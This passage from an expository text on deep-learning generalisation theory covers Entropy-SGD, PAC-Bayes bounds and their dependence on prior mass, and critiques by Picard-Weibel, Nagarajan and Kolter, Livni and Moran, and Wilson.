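The perceptron results also led to new training methods. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, who included Baldassi and Zecchina, designed Entropy-SGD to search for large flat regions in ordinary networks (*Entropy-SGD*, 2016). It replaces the loss at a point with local entropy, which is high if many nearby settings of the weights have a low loss. Before each weight update, a short run of Langevin dynamics explores the surroundings to estimate the direction in which local entropy increases. In experiments on convolutional and recurrent networks, Chaudhari and colleagues found that Entropy-SGD compared favourably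 with existing methods in test error and training time. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) reports that local entropy predicts generalisation well, but Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that flatness did not track test error in the networks they trained with Entropy-SGD.

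## Does a tight bound explain why a network generalises?

A tight bound certifies that a network generalises, but it doesn't explain why unless we also know why the prior favours networks that fit the data. A PAC-Bayes bound can only be tight if the prior puts enough mass on such networks, and the theorems do not establish when it will. Researchers who defend the bounds as an explanation reply that the bounds describe precisely what networks that generalise have in common.

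### What the best possible bound depends on

Picard-Weibel and colleagues studied bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior. Most PAC-Bayes bounds have this form, including McAllester's, Catoni's and the Langford-Seeger bound. Bounds based on Bernstein's inequality are an exception because they also use the variance of the errors.

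The lowest bound of this form that any posterior can achieve depends only on how much prior mass lies at each level of training error.

1. Take any posterior and group the parameter settings by their training error.
2. Within each group, spread the posterior's mass in the same proportions as the prior's. The average training error stays the same, because all the settings in a group have the same error.
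3. The divergence from the prior cannot increase, because the new posterior no longer singles out particular settings within a group.
4. The ratio *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*) now depends only on the training error of *w*. A list of training errors and their prior masses is therefore enough to calculate both the average error and the divergence.

That list does not include the number of parameters or the shape of the good regions. In the one-parameter example, the best posterior covers both valleys. Suppose we cut the wide valley into a million slivers and scattered them across the range. Every solution would be very sharp, but the best bound would be the same. Flatness affects the bounds researchers compute in practice because they usually place a Gaussian posterior around one solution, and a Gaussian cannot cover scattered slivers efficiently.

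The theorem also limits how PAC-Bayes can explain the random-label puzzle. If the best bound is lower for correct labels than for random ones, networks drawn from the prior must fit the correct labels more easily. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a prior is more than a numerical device. A PAC-Bayes theorem holds for any prior, but expecting a useful bound means assuming that the prior suits the data.

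### How much prior mass is enough?

Suppose a prior puts mass *p* on predictors with no training errors and the rest on very bad ones. With the best choice of *λ*, Catoni's bound is then about

√( (ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*) ).

The bound can certify a test error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples only if its numerator is at most 2 × 60,000 × 0.015², which is 27 nats. With *δ* = 0.035, the confidence term takes up 3.4 nats, leaving 23.6 for the prior mass, so *p* must be at least about 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>.

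Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved a version that allows for some training errors. Certifying a test error of *G* requires a prior that puts a mass of at least *αe*<sup>−2*nG*²</sup>/*δ* on predictors with a training error of at most *G*/(1 − *α*), for every *α* between 0 and 1. With *α* close to 0.1, they calculate that the prior must put a mass of at least 5.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> on predictors with a training error of at most 1.65%.

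This looks like a tiny amount, but few predictors are that good. The table compares the requirement with some simple priors for ten-class MNIST.

| How the prior chooses labels | Probability of a training error below 1.65% |
|---|---|
| Guesses a label for each image separately | less than 10<sup>−50,000</sup> |
| Sorts the images perfectly into 20 equal clusters, then guesses a label for each cluster | 10<sup>−20</sup> |
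| Sorts the images perfectly into the ten classes, then assigns the ten labels in a random order | 2.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Needed for Catoni's bound to reach 1.5% | 5.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |

The prior with 20 clusters contains a lot of information about handwritten digits, since each cluster consists of images of a single digit. It still falls short by a factor of more than 10<sup>8</sup>.

However, much of the difficulty comes from Catoni's bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less mass, but do not calculate how much. For predictors with no training errors, the Langford-Seeger bound is 1.5% or lower if the KL divergence is at most 897 nats, which corresponds to a prior mass of at least about 10<sup>−390</sup>. The prior with 20 clusters easily meets this requirement, and so would one with 100 clusters, for which the bound would be 0.4%.

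A prior that guesses each label separately falls far short of even the weaker requirement. The convolutional network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained with a generic prior also fails it, with a KL divergence of about 6,200 nats, seven times the limit. For every bound that the theorem covers, moving prior mass from higher to lower training errors can improve the best guarantee but never weaken it. No other property of the prior can make up for too little mass on good predictors.

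### Priors that training has already made good

Researchers usually meet the requirement by training the prior on part of the data, but they could then use the remaining examples as an ordinary test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues audited 14 published results, comparing each PAC-Bayes bound with a test-set bound for the network at the prior's centre. Both bounds used the same number of held-out examples and the same 96.5% confidence. The table shows five of the 14 results.

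| Data and network | Held-out examples | Test error | Test-set bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.04% | 1.20% | 1.55% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.02% | 2.24% | 2.79% |
| CIFAR10, 15 layers | 18,000 | 14.90% | 15.60% | 16.67% |
| Spambase | 1,840 | 7.7% | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22.3% |

The test-set bound was lower than the PAC-Bayes bound in every case except Electricity. In these experiments, the PAC-Bayes calculation mostly tested a network that had already learned the task, and it was a more complicated way to do so than using a test set.

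Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues were surprised to find that the KL divergence did not grow with the size of the network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that larger networks happened to generalise better on these tasks, so priors trained with them already had more mass at low errors, and moving the posterior away from the prior would have reduced the error less. On this explanation, the small divergence is a consequence of the larger networks' good generalisation and can't be the reason for it.

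### A classifier that defeats the bound

Bounds may also fail for reasons other than a poor prior. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a problem on which a classifier generalises almost perfectly but a large family of bounds fails whatever the prior.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label, and *D* noise coordinates, which are random and unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. The table shows the classifier's output with 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. The output is the sum of a signal part and a noise part, and here a positive sum means a correct answer.

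| Data | Signal part | Noise part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | 4 | 0, give or take about 1 | about 0.004% wrong |
| Training examples | 4 | about 32 | all correct |
| Training examples with their noise coordinates reversed in sign | 4 | about −32 | all wrong |

The classifier has memorised the noise in its training examples. This does almost no harm on new examples, because their noise is nearly unrelated to the memorised noise. But on the reversed set, the memorised noise outweighs the signal every time.

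The reversed set matters because it is exactly as probable as the original training set. The penalty in the bound depends on the classifier and the prior but not on the data set, and the inequality behind the bound limits the gap between training and test error in both directions. For most training sets, the inequality must therefore hold on the reversed set too. The classifier gets every example in the reversed set wrong, although its test error is nearly zero, so the penalty must allow for a gap of almost 1. The same penalty applies to the original training set, which makes the guarantee useless. It remains useless even if we consider only the classifiers that training produces, all of which generalise well.

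Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for two-sided uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap for all the classifiers in a set at once. They extend the result to the two standard ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into one for a network with fixed weights. When the method relies on margins, the bound stays close to 1. When it adds up the changes in error caused by random perturbation, they prove only that the bound is at least about 0.22, which is still thousands of times the test error in the example.

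They found the same effect in a neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network had 100,000 hidden ReLU units, and its test error fell steadily as they increased the number of training points from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of these points wrong.

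The result does not cover bounds for stochastic networks, compressed networks or networks trained with explicit regularisation. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with very few parameters, a low test error and a useful bound, but the result rules out extending that bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that real networks similarly combine a simple overall fit with many tiny fluctuations around the training points, and that compression or random noise may remove the fluctuations. If so, the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy and of Lotfi and colleagues are sound, but they are useful partly because they describe modified networks.

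Some existing bounds can also grow with more training data, even as the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on increasingly large samples of MNIST, with one example per step, and calculated two published bounds based on the size of the weights. When the training set grew tenfold, the test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, while the bounds became nearly five times as large. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

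### An easy problem with no PAC-Bayes guarantee

Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, found a failure that also affects stochastic classifiers. It occurs on one of the simplest problems in learning theory. The inputs are whole numbers, and the correct label is −1 up to some unknown threshold and +1 above it. A learner can pick any threshold that agrees with the examples. With 1,000 examples, the chosen threshold's error is below 0.4% with 95% confidence, whatever distribution the inputs come from.

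PAC-Bayes cannot reproduce this guarantee. Livni and Moran consider any learning algorithm that outputs a posterior, any number of training examples and any large number *N*. They prove that for some distribution of inputs, with labels that follow a threshold exactly, there is at least a 1/16 probability that the posterior has an error above 25%, a KL divergence from the prior above *N*, or both. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

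The reason is that a successful posterior has to switch from −1 to +1 somewhere near the threshold, and exactly where depends on the numbers in the sample. If those numbers could have come from an enormous range, the switch could be in an enormous number of places, and no prior can put much mass on all of them. Livni and Moran extend the argument to every possible algorithm by using Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, to find a large set of inputs on which the algorithm behaves in a regular way.

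The bad distribution depends on the algorithm. If we fix the distribution of inputs first, we can choose a short list of thresholds that always includes a nearly correct one, restrict the algorithm to that list and use a uniform prior over it. This gives a good PAC-Bayes bound. The result therefore doesn't rule out a useful bound for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data.

Livni and Moran's theorem also matters little for numbers stored on a computer. If the inputs are 64-bit numbers, there are about 2<sup>64</sup> possible thresholds, and a uniform prior over them gives a KL divergence of at most 44 nats. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the Langford-Seeger bound is then 5.0%, which is much looser than 0.4% but still useful. So Livni and Moran refute the idea that PAC-Bayes can account for everything that is learnable, but their theorem does not establish how good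 the bounds for neural networks can be.

### The case for calling it an explanation

Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds already account for the behaviour that made neural networks seem mysterious. The random-label experiment led Zhang and colleagues to propose, in a later version of their paper, that a measure of generalisation is inadequate if it gives the same value for natural and random labels. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail this test, but bounds that depend on the prior mass of the solution pass it.

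Wilson thinks this also explains how an enormous network can be simple. A network is simple if its trained weights compress to a small file, however many weights there are. The architecture can be flexible enough to fit any data, as long as it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit.

Wilson shows that this behaviour isn't special to neural networks. One example is a polynomial of order 150, with a penalty on each coefficient that doubles from one order to the next. On data with a simple pattern, the polynomial uses mostly its low-order terms and predicts well. On pure noise, it uses the high-order terms and fits every point. A prior that matches the penalty would reveal this preference for low-order terms, but counting the coefficients would not.

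Gaussian processes reproduce the random-label results on CIFAR10 too. As the share of wrong labels grows, they still fit every training label, but their test error rises and the probability of the training labels under the prior falls.

Double descent is a further test. As a network gets larger, its test error may fall, then rise until the network is about large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. Parameter counts can't explain the second fall. Wilson reports that compression bounds by Lotfi and colleagues fall too, because once networks are large enough to fit the data, larger ones have similar training errors but compress to smaller files. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR100, the number of sharp directions also rises until the network fits the data and then falls.

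A linear model shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose each of *d* features equals the correct output plus independent noise, and there are more features than training examples. Among the weights that fit the data exactly, those with the smallest sum of squares give each feature a weight of roughly 1/*d*. The noise in a prediction then mostly averages out, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, so a model with 10,000 features has about a tenth of the noise of one with 100.

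Wilson cites the 16.6% bound on CIFAR10 to show how tight these bounds can be. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bound used a prior trained on part of the data, so the criticism by Picard-Weibel and colleagues applies to it. The 58.2% bound did not use such a prior, so it is better evidence that trained networks are simple by a measure chosen without using the training data. Wilson also suggests that good solutions take up a larger share of parameter space as networks grow, citing the guess-and-check experiments of Chiang and colleagues, but Peleg and Hein later found that width mostly helped SGD and not random sampling.

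### Certifying, describing and explaining

The two sides agree on the mathematics, and that a good bound needs a prior that already favours good predictors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also accept that compression priors work without any training data. But they think the explanation comes from the idea that networks which generalise tend to be compressible, and that PAC-Bayes itself adds little understanding. Wilson thinks a theorem that turns compressibility into a limit on test error is most or all of the explanation, but says it is still an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

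Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, offers a way to judge this disagreement by asking what a bound is for. A held-out test set is hard to beat for predicting how well a network will do, but the only explanation it gives is that the network does well on unseen data because it did well on other unseen data. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, although the thesis later questions this. The bound should also change in the same way as the generalisation gap when we vary the noise in the labels, the size of the training set or the width of the network. By these criteria, the size of the bound matters less.

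A measure can predict a network's test error accurately without explaining it. Nagarajan trained pairs of networks on the same task with different random choices, such as the starting weights, and counted how often the two disagreed on unlabelled images. The rate of disagreement was close to their test error. An engineer with no labelled data to spare could use this rate to estimate test error, but it doesn't explain why the error is low.

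It therefore helps to separate three claims that a bound might support.

| Claim | What it takes to support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying: the test error is below some limit | A valid bound, from any source | A test-set bound, or a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior trained on part of the data |
| Describing: networks that generalise share some property | A measure, fixed in advance, that changes with the generalisation gap | File size or prior mass, compared for correct and random labels |
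| Explaining: the architecture, the data and the training method produce that property | Reasons that do not rely on having measured the result | A proof that functions suited to the task have a large prior mass and that training finds them |

A bound can be a poor certificate of a network's accuracy and still describe the network well. Dziugaite and Roy's best bound is a worse certificate than 20 correctly classified test images. But because its prior contains no information about digits, the bound shows that the trained network's weights have a great deal of freedom in most directions in parameter space, which the test images cannot show. The 1.55% bound for the convolutional network is a far better certificate, but it describes the network much less well because its prior came from training.

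The teacher calculation by Buzaglo and colleagues comes closer to an explanation, because it derives the prior mass without training a network, using only the architecture and the assumption that a small teacher network can perform the task. One could test that assumption by looking for such a network. But the calculation covers networks drawn at random, so an explanation would still need a reason why gradient descent does at least as well.
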